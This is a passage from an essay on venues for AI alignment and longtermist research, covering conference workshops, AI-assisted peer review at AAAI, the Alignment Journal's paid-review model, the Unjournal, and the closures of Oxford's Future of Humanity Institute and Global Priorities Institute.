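Conference papers are online, and Jenkins and Taylor (2026), in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, think people travel to conferences for the conversations in hallways and at dinner. The two chaired AAAI-26, which more than 10,000 people attended. If they are right, a meeting without proceedings can still offer most of what attracts people.

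FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, organises its Alignment Workshops on roughly this principle. It has held several just before big machine learning conferences: in New Orleans before NeurIPS in 2023, in Vienna before ICML in 2024 and in Singapore before ICLR in 2025. A professor who is curious about alignment but wouldn't travel overseas for it may arrive a day early to attend. In Frickel and Gross's theory, a movement needs to meet possible recruits, and a workshop next to NeurIPS is close to thousands of them.

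The Technical AI Safety Conference started in Tokyo in 2024, far from the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where most safety organisations are. A researcher in Japan could meet possible collaborators at the conference without first having contacts in either place.

Larger conferences also include small meetings. IASEAI set aside a day for workshops in 2026. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* describes one where two researchers linked to DFKI, a German AI research centre, joined colleagues from Freiburg and Oxford to discuss how people can oversee AI systems effectively and what EU law requires. That discussion needs both legal and AI experts, who are unlikely to meet at either field's own conference.

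It is hard to say how many collaborations are due to such events, because people who meet at a workshop might have found each other anyway. When attendance is by invitation, organisers tend to invite people they have heard of. Workshop talks earn little academic credit, though a few alignment meetings, including ILIAD and ODYSSEY, have produced their own proceedings.

Most authors can get comments on a paper before publication and still publish it for credit. AAAI accepts papers already presented at workshops without archival proceedings. In its rules on anonymous review, AAAI (2026) also allows earlier versions on preprint servers, social media and personal websites, as long as those versions don't mention the submission. Forum posts are presumably allowed too. An author could post an argument on a forum, present a better version at a workshop and send the finished paper to the alignment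 track. This is close to the advice of the commenter whose bibliography was half blog posts.

### Too many papers

All of this depends on willing reviewers, who are overstretched. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that AAAI received about 15,000 submissions for its 2025 conference and more than 30,000 for 2026. The 2026 figure counts abstracts, and Jenkins and Taylor report that nearly 26,000 became full papers, from around 70,000 authors. NeurIPS grew from about 15,700 main-track submissions in 2024 to about 21,600 in 2025.

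To cope, AAAI assembled a committee of more than 28,000 people, nearly three times as many as the year before. Even if every member from AAAI-25 had returned, about two-thirds of the committee would have been new. Biswas and colleagues warn that conferences must recruit less experienced reviewers and give them more papers and less time.

Organisers have responded by limiting how many papers each author can submit. AAAI-26 allowed each author ten submissions across the main track and both special tracks. The AAAI-27 submission instructions exclude the special tracks from the limit, but AAAI's *Main Technical Track* gives a maximum of ten AAAI-27 submissions per author, with no stated exception. This discrepancy will affect few people working on alignment.

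The preprint server arXiv went further on 1 October 2026, when it limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* describes the limit as a stopgap in response to AI. Safety researchers rely heavily on preprints, but the cap should do most of them little harm, because few people write more than two papers a month and co-authors can take turns submitting.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted the most unusual rules. Its programme committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit up to five papers each, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, at least twice as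 many as for either of the two previous editions.

Public names could hurt unknown authors, because anonymous review gives someone with no university post a chance to be judged on the paper alone. AI safety has many independent researchers, so it would lose more than most fields if other conferences copied STOC. The videos might suit AI safety better, since a self-taught researcher who understands the work can show that in ten minutes.

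### Reviews written by AI

AAAI has also tried using AI to review papers. At AAAI-26, each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

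Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, about a third of them on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The biggest difference was in finding technical errors, where AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. They did worse on the other three because they overemphasised minor issues, made more technical mistakes of their own and gave slightly more bad advice.

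The results are encouraging but need some caution, because Biswas and colleagues evaluated a system they had built, people chose whether to respond, and everyone knew which review came from a machine. Nearly half of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and about as many agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have noticed. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

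AAAI-27 is continuing the experiment by giving each main-track paper one AI review alongside two human reviews in the first phase. The AI review includes no rating or recommendation and doesn't count as a vote. Human reviewers can read it only after submitting their own, which should stop them from copying it. AI also summarises the reviewers' discussions for senior committee members, but people make all the decisions. AAAI describes this arrangement for the main track, so alignment authors may not get an AI review.

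If they do, it could both help and hurt. A machine that checks every proof is valuable to a field with few specialists, because a reviewer from another area may skip the hard parts. But survey respondents thought the AAAI-26 system was poor at judging which issues mattered most, and alignment authors often need a reviewer to see why an unfamiliar problem is important. AAAI's designers also told the system to cite only published work from relevant venues, so it would not have pointed a human reviewer to the forum post where an idea first appeared.

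### A small field in a large reviewer pool

A safety author at a big conference depends on software to find the right people among tens of thousands. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, explain how it did this. The software first compared a paper's text with each reviewer's past work on OpenReview and gave the pair a score c between 0 and 1. Reviewers could also bid for papers, and the software combined the two into a final score S:

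S = c^b

The exponent b was 0.25 if the reviewer was eager to take the paper, 0.4 if willing, 0.67 if willing "in a pinch", 1 if they had made no bid and 20 if unwilling. Because c is below 1, a smaller exponent gives a higher score.

Suppose a researcher has written mostly forum posts about deceptive models, so her OpenReview profile gives her a text score of only 0.3 for a paper on that topic. If she bids eagerly, her final score is 0.3^0.25, or 0.74, which is higher than the 0.70 of a reviewer who has a text score of 0.7 and doesn't bid. A bid can therefore make up for years of work that the software doesn't count, but only if she is already in the reviewer pool.

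AAAI's reviewer pool is easier to join. The conference expects all authors to join unless they have a serious reason not to, and then vets them for research experience. Alignment submissions therefore add alignment researchers to the pool, although newcomers without much of a record may not pass the vetting.

Cui and colleagues found that subjects with more submissions still tended to get slightly better reviewer matches, which they attribute to a denser supply of suitable reviewers. The difference might be larger for a narrow topic like AI control, which their comparison of broad subject areas would not show separately.

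Bidding also lets friends ask to review each other's papers, so the AAAI-26 software penalised suspicious patterns. In the first phase, it cut the number of cases where two people had bid on and reviewed each other's work to zero, from the 950 that the previous year's method would have produced. It also cut the number of times two past co-authors reviewed the same paper from 1,028 to 158. These changes lowered the total match score by less than 3%.

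These rules probably affect small fields more, because their few specialists have often worked together. Splitting up co-authors makes a paper with unpopular premises less likely to get several sympathetic reviewers, but it also makes favourable reviews more convincing to people outside the field, since the reviewers are less likely to be old friends.

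## Can a dedicated journal do what the online forums could not?

In 2018 the team behind LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum, expecting it to help alignment research more than a new journal would. By 2021 some of its users were asking for something closer to peer review. In October 2026 a different group opened the Alignment Journal to all authors. It offers archival publication and pays its reviewers.

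### Why the first founders chose a forum

When the AI Alignment Forum launched, its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. With the internet, they expected a forum to give researchers much faster and more comprehensive peer review and to help the field develop its own standards. The site opened on 29 October 2018 and replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to the EA Forum.

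A forum was a reasonable choice for such a small field. The founders thought only 50 to 100 people worked in it, so a journal would have struggled to fill an issue. Members could post anything they might mention to a colleague in the lab, including half-formed ideas that no journal would print. Non-members wrote on LessWrong, and members could promote the best of those posts to the Forum.

By late 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments to the AI Alignment Forum, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*. That averages four or five comments per post, but an individual post may still get none.

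### Attempts to review forum posts

In February 2021 three users set out to review Forum posts in depth. adamShimi (2021) asked for candidates in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*. The reviewers planned to ask authors and readers which reviews were useful, and eventually to write guidelines for an official process.

The replies showed that some authors badly wanted feedback. Charlie Steiner had received none on one post. Gordon Seidoh Worley had posted a summary of a published paper to the site, and few people had noticed. John Wentworth wanted authors to be able to invite an all-out attack on an idea they considered finished, so that readers could put more trust in posts that survived. He didn't want this to become the norm, because exploratory work needs readers who tolerate gaps.

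A larger attempt used LessWrong's annual review, in which users vote on older posts and write about them. *Review AI Alignment posts* urged researchers to review alignment posts from 2021. It named the alignment researcher Rohin Shah as someone who wanted more review, but he replied that he had mixed feelings. He had often complained that alignment posts were confused or asserted things without arguing for them. But he expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing, when the useful part of a review is about the details. He also thought typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of papers in the field.

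One commenter objected that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from authors, not be better thinkers. Shah agreed but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. He already gave authors feedback in private, and guessed that making it public would take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. A forum with unpaid reviewers has no good way to solve this problem.

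Another participant thought LessWrong was probably a worse system for safety research than academic publishing. People read a post within days or not at all, while researchers cite a good paper for years. Posts often cite little or no earlier work. The participant wanted to add structured reviews and ratings to the Forum and feared that a separate journal would divide researchers' attention.

Seb Farquhar, commenting on the same post, preferred a journal. Farquhar wrote that alignment researchers avoided peer-reviewed venues because four months counted as a fast decision, few reviewers knew the field, and many reviews showed little effort. Farquhar added that many researchers had never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept. Farquhar imagined a well-funded journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first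 reviews within two weeks. Another commenter had heard a few people suggest a journal or conference, but nothing had come of it, mostly because those people were busy with other work.

### Two trial runs

The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, first tried a small version of a journal by publishing papers from their first meeting, which about 120 people attended in Berkeley in 2024. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) report in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that the organisers got enough good submissions, which had been their main worry, and released nine papers. But the process took more than eight months, four times what they considered acceptable. They had randomly assigned each submitting author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

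*Proceedings of ILIAD* also reports that some academics consider alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature. Some alignment researchers, in turn, consider academics slow, obsessed with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel found substantial truth in many of these complaints and wanted a venue that would keep the strengths of both groups.

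For the second meeting, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers aimed to finish reviews within two months. They offered to pay reviewers and asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a public summary. The proceedings were non-archival.

Writing a paper can help an author even before anyone reviews it. In *research reflections*, a researcher describes writing one for ILIAD over a summer and finding that several separate ideas unexpectedly fitted together. Writing a long forum post to a deadline might have had the same effect, but forum posts rarely have deadlines.

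### The case for a journal

Jess Riedel then became one of the Alignment Journal's two managing editors, with Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency. In their plans for the journal, the founders criticise the existing options. Traditional journals are slow and expensive, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences publish some strong safety work but reward short-term gains in performance over long-term understanding, and their reviewers are rushed. Workshops filter papers poorly, cost a lot to attend and give authors no formal publication. Preprints and forum posts spread instantly, but experts read only the most popular ones carefully.

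The founders chose a journal over a conference because they wanted to publish continuously. Authors can wait for the next deadline if their field has several conferences a year, but alignment has too few for that. Running an event would also take time away from reviewing. Conferences usually recruit reviewers from the people who submit papers, and the founders wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines who might never submit anything.

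A conference in a nearby field has since moved in the same direction. On 29 October 2026 the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers from a conference on reinforcement learning (training AI systems by reward), replaced its yearly deadline with year-round submissions. Its editors explained that when a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, their availability matters more than their expertise. But they kept the conference, where researchers will still present accepted papers.

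A journal will suit mathematicians and philosophers, whose hiring committees will at least recognise the format. A machine learning researcher would usually gain more from a NeurIPS paper. The Alignment Journal's archival rule prevents her from publishing the same work in both, although the editors will consider a substantially extended version of a conference paper. Adding proofs omitted from the conference version isn't enough.

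To help with recognition, the founders promised a DOI for each article and a registered serial number for the journal. Neither authors nor readers pay. The founders also plan to give awards to the best articles, which would let them keep a modest bar for acceptance and still attract strong papers. They worry that editors would then hand out most of the prestige through a process authors can't easily appeal.

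### What the editors will accept

The Alignment Journal's scope is narrower than its name suggests. A submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The claim can be a theorem, a proof that some safety guarantee is impossible, or a conceptual argument precise enough to be shown wrong. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The editors also want more negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts at a formal theory, if the author can explain why they failed.

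They judge papers by three main criteria:

- **Correctness:** Proofs must be true and methods rigorous, and serious caveats must appear prominently, for example in the abstract.
- **Insight:** The paper must improve readers' understanding of intelligent systems. A higher benchmark score usually isn't enough, but a good synthesis of known results can be.
- **Value:** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing to read now.

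The value criterion is the most unusual and probably the hardest to apply. It excludes sound papers that nobody urgently needs, and reviewers who disagree about what matters in alignment will also disagree about which papers those are. Shah's worry about repeating old arguments applies here too, since reviewers have to consider both importance and details.

Editors reject papers without review if they clearly fail these criteria. Common examples are new benchmarks, model attacks that don't engage with theory, surveys without much synthesis, and essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Tests of a model's capabilities or tendencies also need a theoretical or conceptual advance. The editors welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in leading models, so a study of scheming could qualify, but AAAI would be a better venue for a paper that offers only a new deception test.

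The journal welcomes moral philosophy if the paper connects it to alignment. Papers on AI governance and the social effects of AI are currently unlikely to get a review. Most longtermist research, such as work on extinction or pandemics, therefore still lacks a dedicated venue.

Authors must first post a version under their own names on a recognised preprint server, such as arXiv or PhilPapers. A forum post doesn't count. This partly fixes the citation problem, because others can cite the preprint during the review. But a reviewer can also use it to look up the author in seconds, so an independent researcher with no reputation lacks the protection that double-blind review provides at IASEAI.

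### Finding reviewers who are not already friends

The founders announced they would list papers publicly once an editor decided to send them for review. Any researcher can then volunteer to review a paper or suggest someone else. The founders consider letting people volunteer one of the main advantages of forums, where people choose what to read because it interests them. Editors still check each volunteer's expertise.

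Other publishers have tried this. The founders point out that SciPost Physics lists its submissions and invites any researcher to send a report. PeerJ also lets authors show their manuscripts on its *List of manuscripts available for review volunteers*, though volunteers are not guaranteed an invitation to review.

Letting people volunteer to review could help forum authors whom editors miss in their ordinary searches. The danger is that a paper's supporters and opponents will volunteer first. The founders think volunteers are probably much less biased than reviewers suggested by authors, and they will typically invite at most one author-suggested reviewer per paper. Their caution fits Teplitskiy and colleagues' finding that reviewers gave higher scores to authors who had closer co-authorship ties to them.

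A public list also reveals failures. If a listed paper never comes out, readers can infer that the editors rejected it or the author withdrew it. Machine learning researchers are fairly used to this because some of their conferences publish rejections, but mathematicians and philosophers may not be. Feedback on the idea has been more positive than negative, though it presumably came from people already interested in the journal.

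Recruiting reviewers from neighbouring disciplines matters most for the journal's standing. All the editors work on problems related to alignment, so a hiring committee would give more weight to approval from a statistician with no stake in the field than to approval from another insider.

### Reviewer abstracts

Readers of a normal journal learn only that the reviewers' objections weren't fatal. The founders think this wastes most of an expert's effort. They also dislike fully public reviews, because people argue less honestly in front of an audience and the exchanges are tedious to read. Their compromise is the reviewer abstract, which the journal's homepage now calls a "review summary".

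The discussion between authors, reviewers and editor stays private. If the editor accepts the paper, one reviewer writes a short public appraisal that can draw on everyone's comments. The ODYSSEY instructions suggested 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe problems specifically instead of calling something weak. Authors don't have to agree with the appraisal, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept it and the editor can't find a compromise. The organisers had feared such disputes at ODYSSEY, but very few arose.

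The published examples are franker than most authors would be about their own work. An anonymous reviewer called one result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful. Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed Abram Demski's paper on decision theory, warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers looking for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. Rif Saurous pointed out that in a paper about how general abilities emerge in larger models, the mathematical model didn't include learning. The founders chose these three to show the format at its best, so typical ones may be duller.

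Such an appraisal could help a hiring committee that has no time to read the paper. It also partly solves Shah's problem, because the reviewer earns extra money for writing a few public paragraphs at the end and doesn't have to make the whole review suitable for the public.

The founders plan to keep reviewers anonymous during the review and, if the paper is accepted, to publish their names by default. Named reviewers can get some credit and go on record as endorsing the paper, but they may be embarrassed in public if they missed a mistake. A reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected stays anonymous. The founders acknowledge this problem and say they may revise the process.

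### How much should a review cost?

The founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. They gave one possible formula:

Pay = q × ($100 + $20 × p) + $100 × w + $300 × a

Here p is the number of pages without appendices, and w is the number of weeks by which the reviewer beats a four-week deadline. The multiplier q is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one. If the reviewer also writes the reviewer abstract, a is 1, and otherwise it is 0. For a 20-page paper, the formula gives these amounts:

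| | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, plus the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay for 20 pages | $500 | $500 |
| Bonus for quality | $0 | $500 |
| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

On a paper of this length, the bonus for an excellent review equals the bonus for finishing five weeks early. The deadline is only four weeks, so quality can add more to a reviewer's pay than speed can. On a five-page paper the base pay is only $200, so finishing two weeks early earns as much extra as an excellent review. Long papers also cost more to review, which gives editors a reason to prefer short ones. The founders think this can be appropriate, because a long paper takes more of its reviewers' time.

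They consider an average of about $3,000 reasonable for reviewing a paper. By their estimate, a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost. But the editors also have to pay for reviews of rejected papers. If they accepted a third of the papers they sent out for review, reviews would cost $9,000 per published article.

The ODYSSEY trial was cheaper. Reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the abstract. A paper cost around $850, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each and one abstract. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. This may be because payment covered only the first report, or because the conference deadline had passed and no longer motivated them. The founders described the trial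 before they had paid or surveyed the reviewers, and it had no unpaid comparison group, so it shows that the system is workable but not that payment improves reviews.

### What could go wrong with paid review

The founders list several risks, including favouritism. An editor who calls a review of a 20-page paper excellent gives the reviewer another $500, and in a small field the two may be friends. Reviewers might also suspect that editors pay more for positive reports, or waste time arguing about their grades. Most of these risks come from the quality bonus, since anyone can check page counts and dates. A flat rate with a speed bonus would avoid most of these quarrels but give reviewers less reason to be thorough.

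Outsiders might also see the journal as, in the founders' words, "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". Biologists who disliked the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis made a similar accusation about Templeton's grants. Critics could easily repeat it here if the same donors supported the authors, reviewers and journal. Publishing reviewer abstracts is probably the best defence, because it lets sceptics see some of what the money bought.

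Most employees of government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American national laboratories, are not allowed to accept payment for reviewing, and neither are many foreign graduate students on education visas. This matters because government institutes employ some of the people best qualified to judge alignment research. The founders plan to let reviewers donate their fee to charity, but they admit this is a much weaker incentive. They have promised to change or drop the payments if the payments do more harm than good.

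### Who runs the journal?

Eight senior editors decide what the journal publishes. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, and the philosopher Seth Lazar, who has also published in AAAI's alignment track. Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet lead research at independent organisations. The other two are Jan Kulveit and Tim Rudner. For most papers, a senior editor will recruit an action editor, who finds the reviewers and runs the discussion.

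The seven advisers are Scott Aaronson, Paul Christiano, Vincent Conitzer, Marcus Hutter, Geoffrey Irving, Victoria Krakovna and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI. They don't normally handle papers, but one of them may act as an ombudsman for complaints about the editors. This is a useful safeguard because the editors decide how much their colleagues earn.

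These names should help persuade good researchers to submit and review, though they can't replace a publication record. Several of the editors and advisers have ties to AI companies or to the organisations whose researchers are likely to submit, so the journal will need strict rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules were still undecided when the founders published their plans.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added further support, and NTT Research, where Riedel is a senior scientist, gave in-kind support. The journal's parent organisation is Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that also runs ILIAD and a research fellowship. The founders expect the journal to become an independent non-profit later. One year of secure funding is enough to start a journal, but authors need an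 archival journal to last much longer.

In early September 2026 the editors were inviting selected authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. On 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit a paper. The homepage offers reviewers a bonus for early reviews, so that part of the payment plan has survived. It also lists a paper under review on how to let AI agents approve one another's actions when some of them may be misaligned. It will take at least a year or two of articles to tell whether the journal is fast, and longer to tell whether universities respect it.

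### Using AI to run a small journal

The Alignment Journal's founders plan to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, because they think a ban would be impossible to enforce and probably unwise. They would rather build tools that researchers can't easily replicate.

The first would help editors by pointing out specific errors in new submissions that an expert can check quickly. If it proves reliable, it might return a flawed paper to its authors before an editor sees it, and they could resubmit after addressing the valid criticisms. A journal that asks for theorems may need this soon, because AI has made plausible papers much easier to write, as the organisers of STOC found. The editors expect to reject poor submissions by hand at first.

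Another tool would suggest reviewers. In a survey the founders cite, 75% of editors said that finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their job. A language model might detect that a problem in alignment resembles one in economics and suggest an economist whom no alignment paper has cited. Bad suggestions would do little harm, because an editor can ignore them. This is probably the most promising of the plans for a field with few citations to follow.

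The editors may also buy specialised AI reviews at about $30 each. Reviewers would see them only after submitting their own reports, as at AAAI. The founders would like to add private AI feedback on reviewers' drafts later. In a trial at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, a system checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for vague comments, unprofessional language and points that the paper had already answered. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the new one 89% of the time. The Alignment Journal will get few enough papers that an editor could check the feedback before a reviewer sees it.

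### Paying for reviews without a journal

The Unjournal, started by the economist David Reinstein, funds public evaluations of research that authors have posted elsewhere, rather than accepting or rejecting it. It publishes the evaluations with ratings, a manager's summary and the authors' responses. Reinstein called it "not a publication" when he asked for volunteers. It has mainly covered economics and other quantitative social science relevant to global priorities. Reinstein has also written with the Alignment Journal's founders about their plans.

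The Unjournal avoids some of the new journal's difficulties. It is not an archival venue, so authors can seek an evaluation and still submit the paper to a journal. It publishes evaluations even when they are critical, whereas the Alignment Journal keeps its reports on rejected papers private. It can also consider forum posts. The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026) asked whether to evaluate one by the philosopher Toby Ord on how well reinforcement learning scales, and whether to cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal.

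The Unjournal has also compared AI ratings with those of its human evaluators. For the strongest models it tested, overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with one another. This is a modest standard because experts often disagree about papers, and the samples were small and the margins of error wide. Models released since then may do better.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on universities giving academic credit for ratings. The Unjournal wants public evaluation and rating to become a high-status outcome in its own right, but until universities accept that, an economist with an excellent rating still needs a journal article for her tenure file. The Alignment Journal requires much less change from universities, because its authors end up with an ordinary entry on a publication list. But its editors have to reject papers and persuade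 authors to give up publishing elsewhere.

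## How far did longtermist research get inside universities?

Most longtermist research falls outside the Alignment Journal's scope, so a philosopher who writes about extinction or future generations still depends on the journals and departments of an existing discipline. Two institutes at the University of Oxford tried to support such work. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave its researchers freedom to pursue big questions and increasingly ignored academic conventions. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) aimed from the start to publish in philosophy and economics journals. FHI closed in April 2024 and GPI in July 2025.

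### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who was paying for research at Oxford on the coming century. Bostrom wanted to protect a small group from the usual demands of academic life so that it could study humanity's long-term prospects. Anders Sandberg, one of his first hires, recounts the institute's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) and admits that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

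At first FHI couldn't ignore academic conventions. It had three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and they relied partly on ordinary grants, such as a European Union project on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters. Sandberg thinks its researchers wrote some of these on topics they cared less about, to satisfy funders. But they also wrote papers that later authors in the field cited widely.

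Some of FHI's best work was about how to reason when the stakes are very high. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg published an example in the *Journal of Risk Research*. In it, physicists calculate that a new particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their calculation is flawed, and if it is, the real danger is one in a thousand. The possible flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. The numbers are invented, but anyone writing a real safety report needs to ask how reliable their own argument is.

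Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described another problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in 2016. If ten laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Because the most mistaken laboratory in effect decides for everyone, Bostrom and his co-authors argued that groups in this position should give weight to what the others think.

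FHI turned to AI almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its members began to publish at AI conferences, partly because AI researchers doubted there was any real science in AI safety. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students.

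Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Its researchers looked for a neglected topic, showed that they could make progress on it, and hoped that others would take it over. This is a good way to start fields, but it fits badly with a philosophy faculty, which hires people to teach and study the same subjects for decades.

### Why did FHI close?

The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Researchers left and FHI could rarely replace them. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

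In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg writes that bureaucracy gradually suffocated it. His colleagues jokingly defined a unit of work, the "Oxford", as reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also reports that FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy.

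Oxford has given very little explanation for closing FHI. The journalist Tom Ough sent the university detailed questions for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* and received a general statement. It said that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI as a result, and it recognised the institute's important contribution. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the faculty has never made its own reasons public. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI.

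Former staff blame FHI as well as the faculty. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI constantly suffered serious consequences for being uncooperative. The offences Ough described were small, such as travelling without a risk assessment, or failing to cancel a guest's SIM card and leaving the faculty with the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and in his letter criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into those relations and that its informal structure didn't suit a larger organisation.

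Niel Bowerman, a former FHI assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". According to Ough, FHI was by then larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

Another possible factor is an email that Bostrom wrote in 1996. He published it with an apology in January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to release it. In it he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him during an investigation, then told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure. The email can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years before it came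 out.

A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation, because much of FHI's largest grant went unspent. It is hard to divide the blame, since nearly all the detailed testimony comes from people who worked at FHI.

### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI belonged to the same faculty as FHI and later moved into the same building. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director. It studied many of the same questions as FHI, but Ough calls it less zany and "more academically legible". GPI kept hiring after the faculty had stopped FHI from doing so, which suggests that the faculty was objecting to something other than longtermism itself.

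| | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 2005–2024 | 2018–2025 |
| Main disciplines | Philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics | Philosophy, economics and psychology |
| Typical output | Books, technical reports, policy advice and papers in many fields | Working papers and articles in philosophy and economics journals |
| Training | Two-year research posts and doctoral scholarships | Summer fellowships and a predoctoral programme in economics |
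| Reason for closing | Faculty's reasons not public | No published reason |

GPI wanted to work on questions that academics would otherwise neglect and to persuade other academics to take them up. Its staff circulated drafts as working papers, then submitted them to established journals. Publishing there earned them credit that any philosophy department would understand, and reviewers from outside the movement assessed their work.

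The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) lists 40 publications on its website under longtermism, existential risk and population ethics, its largest category. Of these, 19 are journal articles, 7 are book chapters, and 14 were still working papers or technical reports when GPI closed. Three of the chapters are in a book that GPI staff edited, but the journals include some of the most respected in philosophy, such as *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*.

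In economics, GPI relied more on people elsewhere. The papers on its list from *Econometrica*, the *American Economic Review* and the *Journal of Political Economy* are all by affiliates or other outside economists. GPI's own economists published in good but more specialized journals, such as the *Journal of Development Economics*. The affiliates might well have written their papers without GPI, so the list overstates what the institute itself produced.

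GPI did want such a network, though. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, praised the community of philosophers and economists that had formed under Greaves. She then expanded it. Professors rarely move to join an institute, so GPI increasingly supported them where they were, with visits, workshops and research agendas.

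Over seven years GPI held 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures, one in philosophy and one in economics. Its summer fellowships introduced early-career researchers to the field. Its predoctoral programme gave young economists research experience before a doctorate, and GPI reports 14 placements:

- **United States:** Chicago (two), Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown, Columbia, MIT and MIT's business school
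- **Europe:** the London School of Economics (two), Oxford, Toulouse and Zurich

These are excellent places to study economics. Most of the researchers are too early in their careers to have permanent posts, and some will probably work on other subjects.

Good relations with journals and a faculty may have helped GPI avoid FHI's long decline, but GPI still closed at the end of July 2025. Its website gives no reason, and neither the institute nor the university seems to have published one elsewhere.

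### How one argument became a literature

Greaves and William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, first circulated *The Case for Strong Longtermism* as a GPI working paper in 2019. They argued that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. Their basic reasoning was to compare options by expected value, multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability. If the future could contain 100 trillion people, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives in expectation, more than most charities that help people alive today could save.

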